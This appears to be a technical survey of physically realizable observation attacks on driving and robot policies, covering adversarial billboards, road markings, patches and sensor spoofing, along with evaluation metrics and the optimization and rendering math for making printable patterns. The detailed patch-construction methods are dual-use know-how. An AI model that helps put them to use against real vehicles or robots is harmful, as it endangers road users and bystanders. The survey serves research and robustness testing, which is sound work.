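# Physically Realizable Observation Attacks on Driving and Robotic Control Policies

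## How an attacker can change what a robot or car perceives

An observation attack changes what a machine perceives without altering its software. It targets a policy, the learned function that turns sensor readings into actions, such as setting a car's steering and speed or moving a robot arm's gripper. The policy gets all its information about the world from those readings, so an attacker who can alter them can change how the car drives or the robot grasps without breaking into its computer. An attack is physically realizable if it can reach the policy through the machine's surroundings or sensors, for example through a printed sheet, a painted road or a false radio signal. Researchers have aimed such attacks at steering networks, lane-keeping systems and robot arms. The field grew out of work on video games, where the attacker edited the image before the game-playing program received it.

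### The control loop

At time t, a robot and its surroundings are in some state s_t, which includes the robot's position and speed, the positions of other vehicles, and the colour of the traffic light. Sensors turn the state into an observation o_t, the policy π turns the observation into an action a_t, and the action helps determine the next state.

o_t = O(s_t)

a_t = π(o_t)

s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

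O covers everything between the world and the array of numbers that enters the policy, including the light, the lens and the image processing. The function f describes how the world itself behaves, including tyres, gravity and other drivers. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022) give the example of a policy that stops the car whenever it observes a red light. An attacker deliberately widens the difference between observation and state. Demontis and colleagues point out that the two may differ even without an attacker, because sensors are imprecise.

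*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an adversary ν to the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The adversary shows the policy a false state ν(s) instead of the true state s, chosen from a permitted set B(s), such as the range of plausible sensor errors. The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on the true state s and that action. The paper gives the example of a car that receives wrong GPS coordinates, follows a route that would be safe from the reported position, and hits a wall.

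"Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations" proves that the loss in expected total reward is at most α times the largest change in action probabilities (in total variation distance) that any permitted perturbation can cause. Here α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R_max, where R_max is the largest single-step reward in absolute value and γ, a number below one, sets how much later rewards count. The guarantee is weak over long runs. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, α is about 19,800 R_max, while the best and worst possible totals are only 200 R_max apart. The bound is therefore informative only when the largest change in action probabilities is about 0.01 or less. α is this large because the theorem allows for small errors in individual actions to add up over many steps.

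### Three points of entry

The most direct attack modifies the input tensor, the array of numbers that the software passes to the policy. The attacker adds a perturbation η_t, which can be different for every frame, so the policy's action is a_t = π(o_t + η_t). This requires write access to the machine's perception software, and an attacker with that access could probably send false steering commands too.

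An attack on the sensor leaves the world unchanged but corrupts the measurement, so the observation becomes o_t = O′(s_t). An attacker can place a transparent film over a lens, use a laser to create false returns in a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light pulses), or transmit a counterfeit satellite signal. The last two are examples of sensor spoofing, or feeding a sensor a false signal. Cameras get most of the attention, but *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, also lists radar, inertial sensors, depth cameras and proprioceptive sensors, which measure the robot's own posture, among the sensors robots depend on.

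In a scene attack, the attacker adds an object or pattern δ to the world and an intact sensor records it: o_t = O(s_t ⊕ δ), where ⊕ means "with δ placed in it". An adversarial patch is a flat printed pattern optimized to change a model's output, and an adversarial texture is a similar pattern wrapped around a three-dimensional object. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu et al., 2022) classifies both a film on the lens and a patch on a stop sign as physical attacks, because both act before the camera has formed its image. It reserves "digital" for later changes to the pixels. The same projector can alter the scene when aimed at a road sign or the measurement when aimed at the lens.

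A scene attack can use body movement instead of a pattern. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Policies* that pedestrians and other drivers can influence a car's camera image only in physically possible ways, so they cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. The researchers then trained an opponent against a simulated humanoid runner, whose policy was fixed. The runner had to get past the opponent to a finish line. The opponent learned to collapse into contorted postures on the ground and won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary blocker. When the researchers froze the runner's reading of its opponent's position, the runner won 99 percent of games. The opponent had therefore won almost entirely by changing what the runner observed, not by blocking its path.

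Poisoned training data falls outside this section because it alters the policy π before deployment; *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) classes it as a training-time threat. Backdoors fall partly within it because they need both a tampered policy and a trigger in view. For this reason, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) places triggers beside sensor spoofing at the sensory boundary.

A study of scene attacks may apply its perturbation directly to the image tensor, so anyone judging a test has to check where the perturbation entered in the experiment. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested patches against a simulated robot arm by pasting a 50-by-50-pixel square at the same place in every camera image, and they excluded printed patches from their scope. A printed patch on the table would instead slide, shrink and tilt in the image as a camera on the robot's wrist moved.

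### What changes when the attacker works through the scene

A poster must mislead the car with the same printed pattern at every distance and angle from which the car sees it, whereas the adversary modelled by Zhang and colleagues can choose a new perturbation for every state. In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to design a roadside billboard that would mislead a steering network in every frame of a drive past it, because the car may correct a single wrong steering angle at the next frame. Different speeds and routes yield different frames, so they optimized the billboard jointly over many views that a passing car might capture. They calculated how far a steering error would take the car off track as v · i · sin(α′ − α), where v is speed, i is the time between decisions, α′ is the misled angle and α is the correct angle (unrelated to the constant α above). At 40 mph and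 0.2 seconds between decisions, an error of 16.24 degrees puts the car one metre off track.

That formula assumes that the car turns immediately to whatever angle the network outputs, but production cars limit how fast the steering can change. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) examined a lane-centering system in which a network finds the lane lines and conventional control code computes the steering. The code let the steering angle change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, so completely fooling one camera frame would shift a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. To leave a highway lane, the car had to drift 0.735 metres within 2.5 seconds, the average reaction time of a driver. About fifty frames fit into that time, and fifty separate shifts would add up to only 15 millimetres, so the attack works only if the wrong steering builds from frame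 to frame.

The build-up also changes the images the attacker must plan for. If a patch bends the detected lane to the right, the car steers right, and the next frame shows more of the road on that side, with the patch further to the left. Video from an undisturbed drive doesn't contain these frames, so Sato and colleagues synthesized them using a model of the vehicle's motion and a perspective transformation.

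Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, learned a model of f from simulated drives. At each step they computed where a fixed rectangle on the ground would appear from the car's current position, warped the pattern to fit, ran the policy and predicted the next view. They then adjusted the pattern using gradients computed back through 25 such steps. In a simple racing game with a top-down view, the optimized pattern reduced the car's reward by 18 to 32 percent, depending on the stretch of track, while a random pattern reduced it by 0 to 11 percent. Any new object may disturb a policy a little, so this comparison is needed to tell how much of the damage came from the optimization.

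The loop also gives the agent chances to recover. Buddareddygari and colleagues found that their attack weakened once part of the object was outside the view, and that planning for 30 steps instead of 25 made the strongest patterns slightly less effective, because the object had left the scene by then. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on a simulated road. They recorded a car that swung off its path on a straight stretch and then steered back. They attribute the recovery to the policy's training, which included drives from randomly shifted starting positions.

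Removing an adversarial patch does not guarantee that a robot will recover. Wu and colleagues let a patch act on the robot arm for about two seconds after it first took effect, then removed it and let the policy continue with clean images. The policy completed 36.2 percent of the long tasks, compared with 95.7 percent after a random patch of the same size. No object had left the workspace, and every failure came from running out of steps, so a longer limit might have allowed some runs to succeed. After random action errors of equal size, the policy still finished 89.9 percent of the tasks, so the size of the errors does not explain the gap. These results come from simulation with one family of patches, but they mean that a tester who stops measuring when the patch leaves view will miss part of the harm.

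### Reinforcement learning, imitation and vision-language-action models

Engineers can train the policy π by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and those that lead to higher reward become more likely. They can also use imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, often a human driver or operator. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a VLA with a vision encoder, a projector that passes image features to a language model, the language model itself, and an action head.

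*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the output for a typical arm as seven numbers: three changes of position, three of rotation, and a gripper that is open or closed. The model picks each change from 256 bins. Neighbouring bins are so close in value that an attack barely alters the movement if it only shifts the output into the next bin. A model can be both a VLA and an imitation policy, because "VLA" refers to its design and "imitation" to how it was trained. The VLAs in the attack literature mostly learned from demonstrations.

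How a policy was trained matters little to someone who attacks it after deployment. Operators of safety-critical systems, as Gleave and colleagues note, normally validate a model and then freeze it. What remains is a fixed function from observations to actions, and the attacker needs either its gradients (a white-box attack) or the chance to feed it inputs and watch the outputs. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, show how little of the training enters. They treated the policy's own preferred action as the correct answer y, and moved every pixel of the input x by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss J on that answer:

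η = ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the frozen weights. The formula does not include the reward, so the same method can be applied to a policy trained by imitation.

A successful attack exposes a weakness in one network, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness. Huang and colleagues found that Atari policies trained with the DQN algorithm were more vulnerable to attack than policies of the same architecture trained with TRPO or A3C. But all three algorithms are forms of reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning itself. It also included at most three policies for each combination of game and algorithm.

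Boloor and colleagues tested the same attack lines on the road against a driving model trained by imitation learning and one trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained model committed more infractions, but it also drove worse in unfamiliar settings without an attack, and the researchers said the two models had little in common beyond camera input and control output. Showing that the training method caused the difference would require two policies with the same architecture, the same inputs and equal skill on roads without the attack lines.

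Reinforcement learning has its own vulnerabilities. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as targets. An attacker can corrupt a reward only where training uses one, and observation attacks on a frozen policy do not exploit this weakness.

### From game screens to robot arms

Huang and colleagues published their attacks on game-playing agents in February 2017. In many cases, a change of one thousandth of the brightness range per pixel cut the score by half or more. The altered frames were identical to the originals when stored as 8-bit images, so an 8-bit camera could not have delivered the attack. The researchers still suggested that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), published in May, described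 attacks on an agent that played Pong.

Driving researchers began testing physical attacks at the end of 2018. Zhou and colleagues printed their billboards and measured average steering errors of up to 26.44 degrees, but the test was open-loop, so the network processed recorded footage and its output didn't steer a car. Three months later, in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) ran the first version of their road-line attack as a closed-loop test in the driving simulator CARLA, where each steering command determined what the camera recorded next. In 2020, Sato and colleagues injected the trace of an attack into a real car, which then hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking on.

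Attacks on VLAs began in late 2024, when Wang and colleagues reported that patches raised task failure rates by up to 100 percent in simulation and 43 percent on a physical robot. Later papers assume a more limited attacker. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker use only the first part of a robot's movement to create a patch, which must then stay fixed. They also tested the attack on real robots. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker can place a single natural-looking patch in the robot's view but cannot alter the weights, the training data, the robot's state or the instruction.

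## Choosing the threat model, the measures and the controls

The same printed patch can seem very harmful or harmless depending on where a tester puts it, how long it stays in the camera's view and what counts as a failure. The tester therefore needs to define the threat model (what the attacker knows, can change and wants) before building an attack. A tester who defines it afterwards may be tempted to describe whichever attacker fits the best result.

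| Choice | What to write down | What a successful attack then supports |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Weights, queries (and how many), or neither | With weights: the weakness exists. Without them: an outsider could exploit it |
| What may change | The object or sensor, and everything the attacker leaves alone | Harm through that channel |
| Placement and size | Position relative to the task, physical size, share of the image | Harm at that position and size |
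| Exposure | Start and end, or the interval between disturbed frames | Harm at that duration |
| Goal | Any failure, or one named behaviour | Disruption, or control |

### The attacker's knowledge and reach

A white-box attack suits a manufacturer looking for weaknesses in its own policy, because the attack uses the policy's gradients to find a harmful pattern quickly. If the attack fails, the manufacturer has learned only that one optimizer did not find such a pattern.

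Some outside attackers can send images to a policy and read back its actions. A claim about this kind of access means little without the number of queries. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an attacker with this access updated a patch 100 times. The simulated robot failed 49 percent of its runs when each update used 128 queries (12,800 in total), and all of them when each update used 2,048 (204,800 in total).

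An attacker without even that access can optimize a pattern on one model and hope it transfers to another. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimized patches on a robot policy called FastWAM and tried them on four others without using those policies' weights, gradients or test runs. Their attacker did have the simulator's camera parameters, depth data and object positions, so the attack was black-box only with respect to the policies. The partial-observation attack by Wang and colleagues assumes an intermediate level of access. The attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run, but can read the model's attention maps, which link words of the instruction to parts of the image.

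An experiment should hold fixed everything the attacker is not allowed to change. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on the cameras of two driving policies and left the other sensors alone, which isolates the policies' dependence on cameras. Liu and colleagues laid a simulated patch on the table and made the patch permeable to the robot arm. Because the patch could not block anything, it could cause failures only through the cameras.

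Placement can matter more than the pattern. Liu and colleagues put a 25-centimetre square patch beneath an object the robot had to handle, and FastWAM completed 32.5 percent of its tasks. It completed 73 to 86 percent with the same patch at three fixed spots on the table. Even a random pattern beneath the object was more harmful than that, cutting success to 62.25 percent. Testers can defend placing the patch beneath the object as a bad case, but the result then applies to an attacker who knows which object the robot will reach for and can slip a sheet under it. They should report the patch's size both in centimetres and as a share of the image, since it fills more of a wrist camera's view as the arm comes down.

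Continuous exposure gives the attacker the best chance, and it is realistic for a workbench, where a sheet might lie all day, but a car passes a roadside sign in seconds. Sahu and colleagues compared disturbing every frame, every fourth frame and every eleventh frame (about twice a second at 20 frames per second). Simulated blur cut the driving score (defined below) of Transfuser, a policy trained by imitation, from 100 to 0.13 when it affected every frame, to 18 at every fourth frame and to 36 at every eleventh.

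A test of whether the robot stays reliable can count any failure. Claiming that the attacker controls the robot requires a targeted test, which checks whether the robot fails in the way the attacker intended. Liu and colleagues used tasks with two objects to move and put the patch under the second object. In 265 of 293 failed runs, the robot still handled the first object correctly, so the attacker had largely chosen where the task went wrong, which could not be inferred from the overall failure rate.

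### Success rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of trials under attack in which the policy fails its task. The name can mislead, because policies also fail without an attacker. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, *Hidden in Plain Sight* lists an "ASR" of 23.5 percent for the open-source VLA OpenVLA with no patch in view, and 39.5 percent with an ordinary, unoptimized picture. One rival attack in the same comparison reached 42.3 percent, only 2.8 points more than the picture. On the longest tasks, that attack reached 60 percent and the picture 67 percent.

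One remedy is to count only cases that the model gets right without a patch. *InfraPatch* (2026), a study of models that interpret infrared images, does this and states the denominator, for example 157 successes in 165 valid cases. The method works well for a model that always gives the same answer to the same image, but robot runs vary. Suppose a policy fails a fifth of its runs at random, and the tester keeps only the starting positions from which it succeeded once. The policy will still fail about a fifth of the repeats without a patch, so the tester has to repeat the runs without a patch as well as those with one.

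ASR also doesn't measure delay. Wang and colleagues add a normalized version, which counts a failed run as 1 and a slower but successful run as the fraction of its spare steps that the delay used up. In one setting with long tasks, an attack had an ASR of 12 percent but a normalized ASR of 73.3 percent, because the runs that still succeeded used about 70 percent of their spare steps on average.

The targeted attack success rate (T-ASR) is the share of trials in which the policy does what the attacker chose. The tester must specify that behaviour in advance and check for it in the robot's movements, because a model can produce the attacker's output without the attack taking effect. In *AgentHijack* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, the models produced the chosen text in 507 of 600 trials but carried out the attack in only 122. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also measures attack precision,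 the share of steps in a run that match the chosen action, averaged over runs. An arm that freezes and an arm that misses the cup both count as successes under ASR, but if the attacker wanted the arm to freeze, only the first scores highly on attack precision.

### Action error and the closed loop

Action error measures how far a policy's actions lie from reference actions. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, averages the absolute difference over N camera frames, H future steps and J joints:

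MAE = (1 / NHJ) · Σ_n Σ_h Σ_j |â_(n,h,j) − a_(n,h,j)|

Here â is the predicted action and a is the action a human demonstrated. In an attack test, a can instead be the policy's own action on the clean image. For a steering network, the error is the difference in steering angle. The measure is easy to compute because it needs only recorded frames and no robot has to move.

That also makes it an open-loop test, and Cowling's results show that such a test can predict success badly even without an attacker. Cowling trained four kinds of policy by imitation to put a ball in a basket with a real robot arm. With 200 demonstrations, the ranking by action error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success. The version with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In most runs it never left its rest position, and testing on recorded demonstrations could not reveal this fault because the demonstrator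 always moved. Part of the reversal came from scoring the policies over different numbers of steps. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded in 38 and 73 percent of runs.

Averaging error over a whole run is another problem, because most of the run is uneventful and a small error matters far more when the gripper closes. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports that error averaged over all steps ranked policies backwards when they differed in the amount of training data. Error measured only in the critical intervals ranked 27 policies much more reliably, with a correlation of −0.87 between error and success.

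A policy that seems protected in an open-loop test can also lose that protection under feedback. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated arms by imitation on noisy object positions. The policies learned to discount the position reading and rely partly on the arm's own posture, which is a good clue in the demonstrations because a human is steering the arm towards the object. On recorded frames, one type of policy responded to only a quarter of a false shift in the object's position. But once the policy moves the arm itself, the posture reflects the policy's own aiming error. All 15 policies that met the study's entry conditions followed a constant shift further than their open-loop scores implied, and 8 followed it fully. An attacker who spoofs a steady offset could therefore do much more harm than tests on recorded frames suggest.

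In driving, the error in a single frame can instead overstate an attack's effect, because steering limits may absorb a large mistake. Sahu and colleagues criticize an earlier study for counting an attack as successful whenever the steering error passed a threshold, even if no traffic violation followed.

Action error can show that a pattern affects the policy's output, and it can help a tester discard weak patterns with little effort, but showing that the pattern makes the robot fail requires closed-loop runs. *WorldToken* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.98 between action error and success across 50 simulated policies, although in one comparison both fell. The relationship looks weaker on real robots. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a study in which low action error had an average correlation of only 0.308 with real-world success, compared with 0.924 for closed-loop simulation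 that visually matched the real scene.

### Lane deviation and the driving score

Lane deviation is the car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane. Sahu and colleagues compute it at every frame as

L_dev = |(x_car − x_lane) · n|

where x_car is the car's position, x_lane the corresponding point on the lane's centre line, and n a vector of length one perpendicular to the lane. The average can hide a crash. When blur hit every fourth frame, Transfuser stayed within 0.13 metres of the centre on average, closer than the 0.23 metres it managed without an attack, but it had three collisions. The largest deviation and the number of collisions belong beside the average.

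The CARLA simulator's public leaderboard combines progress and violations in a driving score, DS = R × P. R is the percentage of the route completed. P starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* sets the penalty at 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80 percent of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores

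DS = 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6

*SimLingo* (2025) lists the same penalties for vehicles and red lights under version 2.0. In March 2025 CARLA changed the formula because entrants had found they could score higher by stopping early than by driving on and risking further penalties. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the penalty multiplier to 1 / (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients), where the coefficients are now 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. Under this formula, the same drive scores 80 / (1 + 0.7 + 0.4), or about 38.1. Papers therefore need to state the leaderboard version when they report a score.

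Under either formula, a car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50, more than the car that hit another vehicle. An attack that stalls traffic can therefore score about the same as one that causes crashes, so a tester should report R, P and each type of infraction separately. For example, with severe simulated electromagnetic interference in every frame, Transfuser covered only 0.26 percent of its route but kept a perfect P of 1.

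One route is also too little evidence. Sahu and colleagues used a single route of 1,130 metres, on which the second policy, Interfuser, scored 74.24 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Under interference it scored 100 in three of nine settings. Small changes in timing probably altered the traffic the car met, since interference is unlikely to improve driving. Only repeated runs on several routes could separate this effect from that of the attack.

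### How much the optimization adds

Part of the damage from an optimized patch comes from its size and position, and the rest comes from its particular pattern. The random-patch baseline measures the first part. Liu and colleagues ran 400 simulated episodes per policy and condition on FastWAM, whose internal features they had used to optimize the patch, and on LaWAM, which they had not used in the optimization. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, for the stronger of their two patches on these policies.

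| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch | Total drop | Drop from random patch | Added by optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.25 | 32.5 | 63 | 33.25 | 29.75 |
| LaWAM | 99 | 92.25 | 36.75 | 62.25 | 6.75 | 55.5 |

The total drops are almost equal, but optimization accounts for 47 percent of FastWAM's (29.75 of 63) and 89 percent of LaWAM's (55.5 of 62.25). More than half of FastWAM's drop came from having any patterned square under the object. Without the random patch as a control, both results would look like evidence of a powerful pattern.

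FastWAM completed only 62.25 percent of tasks with the random patch, which limited how many points the optimized patch could take off its success rate. Of the tasks each policy still completed with the random patch, the optimized patch removed 48 percent for FastWAM and 60 percent for LaWAM, a much smaller gap than the one in percentage points. The results therefore do not show that the attack works better on the model it was not built for.

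Averages over task families can also hide a null result in one family. In the Spatial family, FastWAM completed 55 of 100 tasks with the random patch, and 49 and 58 with the two optimized patches. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that optimization made the patch more effective in that family.

The control should resemble the attack in every way except that it is not optimized. Random noise is a fair control for a noisy patch, but a patch that looks like a photograph should be compared with an ordinary photograph, as in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Several control patterns are better than one, since a single pattern may happen to be unusually harmful.

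### Faults that make a result uninterpretable

Wang and colleagues' simulation tables give failure rates under attack but not without a patch. Their 12 percent failure rate on long tasks under attack is hard to reconcile with *Hidden in Plain Sight*, where OpenVLA failed 46.3 percent of long tasks without a patch. The model versions or test conditions may have differed, but without a baseline from the same tests, readers can't tell how much of any failure rate is due to the attack.

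In Wang and colleagues' tests on a real arm, a printed patch cut success from 72 percent without the patch to 12 percent on one task, and from 58 to 8 percent on another, with 50 trials per condition. They report no trials with an unoptimized sheet of the same size, so we can't separate the effect of optimizing the patch from the effect of placing any sheet in the scene, as the FastWAM calculation does.

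**Successes selected after the fact.** Suppose a policy fails 20 percent of its runs with or without a pattern on the table, and a tester tries 20 useless patterns for ten runs each. The chance that at least one pattern coincides with five or more failures is about 49 percent. Reporting only that pattern would give an ASR of 50 percent or higher by chance. The tester should pick the pattern on one set of trials, measure it on fresh ones and report how many patterns were tried. Malili went further by recording the decision rule and predicted numbers for every test before collecting data, then publishing the predictions that failed.

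**The patch can cover the target.** A robot that can't see the cup will miss it, whether the cup is hidden by an optimized pattern or a blank card. Wang and colleagues paste their simulated patch over the part of the image the model attends to most when reading the instruction, which may well contain the object it has to pick up. Liu and colleagues avoid this by drawing the patch behind any object that stands in front of it. If the patch has to cover part of the target, a random patch in the same position shows how much harm the covering does. If the random patch already brings the success rate close to zero, the trial can't show whether the optimized pattern does any further harm, and the tester has to move or shrink the patch.

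## Optimizing a pattern that still works when a camera sees it

A pattern that fools a policy in one image often stops working once the camera moves, the light changes or a printer alters the colours. Researchers therefore build those changes into the optimization. The standard method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for the pattern that does best on average over many simulated views:

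p* = argmin_p E_τ[L(π(C(s, p, τ)))]

Here p is the pattern, stored as a grid of colour values, and s is the state of the scene. τ is a randomly drawn set of conditions, such as viewing angle, distance and brightness. C produces the image a camera would record of scene s containing pattern p under conditions τ, and π is the policy that receives the image. The loss L falls as the policy's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. E_τ averages the loss over many draws of τ, and p* is the pattern with the lowest average.

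Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. At each step they sampled new viewing conditions, rendered the object, computed the loss and used its gradient to adjust the object's colours. They then 3D-printed a turtle and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs. It labelled a baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. The classifier only labels images, so these results don't show how a car or robot would act.

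The range of conditions matters when judging a test. For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues let brightness vary by a factor of four and allowed any rotation, but the farthest camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. A car approaching a sign covers a much wider range of distances. EOT guarantees nothing outside the sampled conditions. Widening them usually requires a more conspicuous pattern, and if the range is too wide, no pattern works.

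Athalye and colleagues tested 200 simulated objects from newly drawn viewpoints that they had not used in the optimization. The classifier gave the attacker's label in 83.4 percent of views on average, but in far fewer views for some objects.

The loss depends on the attacker's goal. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked driving models that output waypoints, the points the car should pass through next. To stop the car, they minimized the sum of squared distances from the car to its waypoints, which is zero when every waypoint is at the car. To steer it, they penalized differences from a chosen speed and angle. Liu and colleagues wanted one patch to disrupt ten robot tasks that require different movements, so they changed the policy's internal features rather than targeting a particular wrong action. Their loss pushed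 the features computed just before the action as far as possible from their values on the clean image.

### From pattern to pixels

Liu and colleagues' patch has 50 by 50 coloured cells, each five millimetres wide. Their version of C starts with the patch's four corners. It finds where each corner lies in the room and projects it into the camera's image. A corner that is X metres to the side of the camera's axis, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead appears at

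u = f · X / Z

v = f · Y / Z

where u and v are distances in pixels from the image centre and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The four projected corners determine a homography, a mapping that takes every point on a flat surface to its place in the image. For each pixel inside the projected outline, the program runs this mapping backwards and blends the colours of the four nearest cells.

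The next step is occlusion. At every pixel, the program compares the distance to the patch with the distance to whatever was already there. A mask M is 1 where the patch is nearer (within a small tolerance) and 0 where something stands in front of it. The final image is

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · W

where I is the original image and W is the projected patch. Without the mask, the patch would show through the robot's arm, and the optimization could produce a pattern that depends on pixels no real camera would record.

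The program also shifts the patch's colours at random. Liu and colleagues apply the same random brightness and contrast settings to both of the robot's cameras, because both see the same sheet in the same light. Athalye and colleagues added a separate random error for each colour channel after finding that their 3D printer's colours varied from print to print. Wong and colleagues softened the patch's edges to imitate how a distant patch blurs into its background.

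Another option is to photograph these variations. Wei and colleagues describe a traffic-sign attack called RP2 that uses photographs to capture real changes in distance, angle and light. Photographs include effects that a programmer might forget to simulate, but Athalye and colleagues object that the method needs many photographs and doesn't extend clearly to three-dimensional objects. Wei and colleagues also note that researchers often don't know how much each simulated transformation contributes to robustness. A long list of transformations in a paper is therefore weak evidence that the printed pattern will work.

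### How much detail survives

Suppose a camera has a focal length of 200 pixels and takes images 256 pixels wide and high, which gives it a field of view of about 65 degrees. A 25-centimetre patch that faces the camera from half a metre away is 200 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 100 pixels wide. At two metres it is 25 pixels wide. If it then tilts back by 60 degrees, its height in the image halves, because cos 60° = 0.5.

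| View | Size in the image (pixels) | Pixels filled | Pattern cells per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m, facing the camera | 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| 2 m, facing the camera | 25 × 25 | 625 | 4 |
| 2 m, tilted 60° | 25 × 12.5 | about 310 | 8 |

At half a metre, each cell covers four pixels and the camera can record the whole pattern. At two metres, each pixel averages four cells, so a checkerboard of black and white cells appears plain grey. Stripes must be at least one centimetre wide to remain visible at that distance, and stripes running across the tilted patch must be at least two centimetres wide. Only a pattern with large shapes can work in all three views.

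Patches on a road lose detail even faster. For a camera at height h above a flat road, a marking of length L at distance Z is about f · h · L / Z² pixels high, so doubling the distance cuts its height in the image to a quarter. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) attacked a robot that has a camera on its wrist by colouring the surface of a mustard bottle. They used a bottle because it stays visible from the side, where a flat patch almost disappears. They optimized the colours for distant views before near ones.

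In the example's tilted view, each pixel covers eight cells, but the program blends only the nearest four, so the simulated image keeps detail that a real lens would average away. The optimization may come to rely on that detail. Blurring the pattern before sampling it reduces this error. Liu and colleagues tested their finished patches with the simulator's own renderer instead of the projection program, so their simulated success rates do not depend on that program's accuracy.

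### Penalties for colour and fine detail

A screen can show colours that a printer can't reproduce. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives a non-printability score that measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest printable one:

NPS(p) = Σ_i min_(c in C_print) ‖p_i − c‖²

Here p_i is the colour of pixel i, and C_print is a list of printable colours, which a tester can obtain by printing a colour chart and photographing it. The score is zero if every colour in the pattern is on the list.

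A second penalty, total variation, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) defines it for a pattern of m by n pixels as

TV(p) = (1 / mn) · Σ_(i,j) √[(p_(i,j+1) − p_(i,j))² + (p_(i+1,j) − p_(i,j))²]

If black is 0 and white is 1, a 50-by-50 checkerboard scores about 1.4. A square with one black half and one white half scores 0.02, because only the pixels along the dividing line contribute. The penalty therefore favours the large shapes that a camera can still resolve at two metres.

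Wong and colleagues added both penalties to the attack loss, each with its own weight. If the weights are too high, the pattern is smooth and printable but doesn't affect the policy, so an attack may fail only because the tester chose the weights badly. Athalye and colleagues used the random colour errors in EOT instead of a list of printable colours. Their method suits a printer whose errors vary, since a fixed list describes only the print it came from. They expected a more precise model of the printer to allow a less visible pattern.

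### Getting a gradient out of a simulator

To improve the pattern, the optimizer needs to know how the loss changes with each colour value. The chain rule splits this into three factors:

∂L/∂p = (∂L/∂a) · (∂π/∂o) · (∂C/∂p)

where o is the image and a the policy's action. For a white-box attacker, the first two are easy to compute because the policy is a neural network. The third describes how the image changes with the pattern, and ordinary simulators don't supply it. CARLA and the drone simulator AirSim both use Unreal Engine, a game engine that *ALLUDE* (2026) describes as non-differentiable. It returns a finished picture with no record of how each pixel depended on the texture.

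The missing information can be quite simple. Athalye and colleagues point out that, once the pose and lighting are fixed, a basic renderer makes each image pixel a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant:

image = A · p + b

The derivative of the image with respect to the texture is just the matrix A. A was built using a renderer modified to output which point of the texture each pixel showed, and it was recomputed for every new pose. Gradients for an object's shape are harder to obtain, because a small movement of an edge can switch a pixel abruptly from one surface to another.

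Many researchers avoid the problem by pasting the pattern into saved images. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) criticize this in *UNDREAM* because pasting doesn't account for the scene's light and materials. The pattern then looks different when the simulator renders it on a surface in the scene, and the attack may fail.

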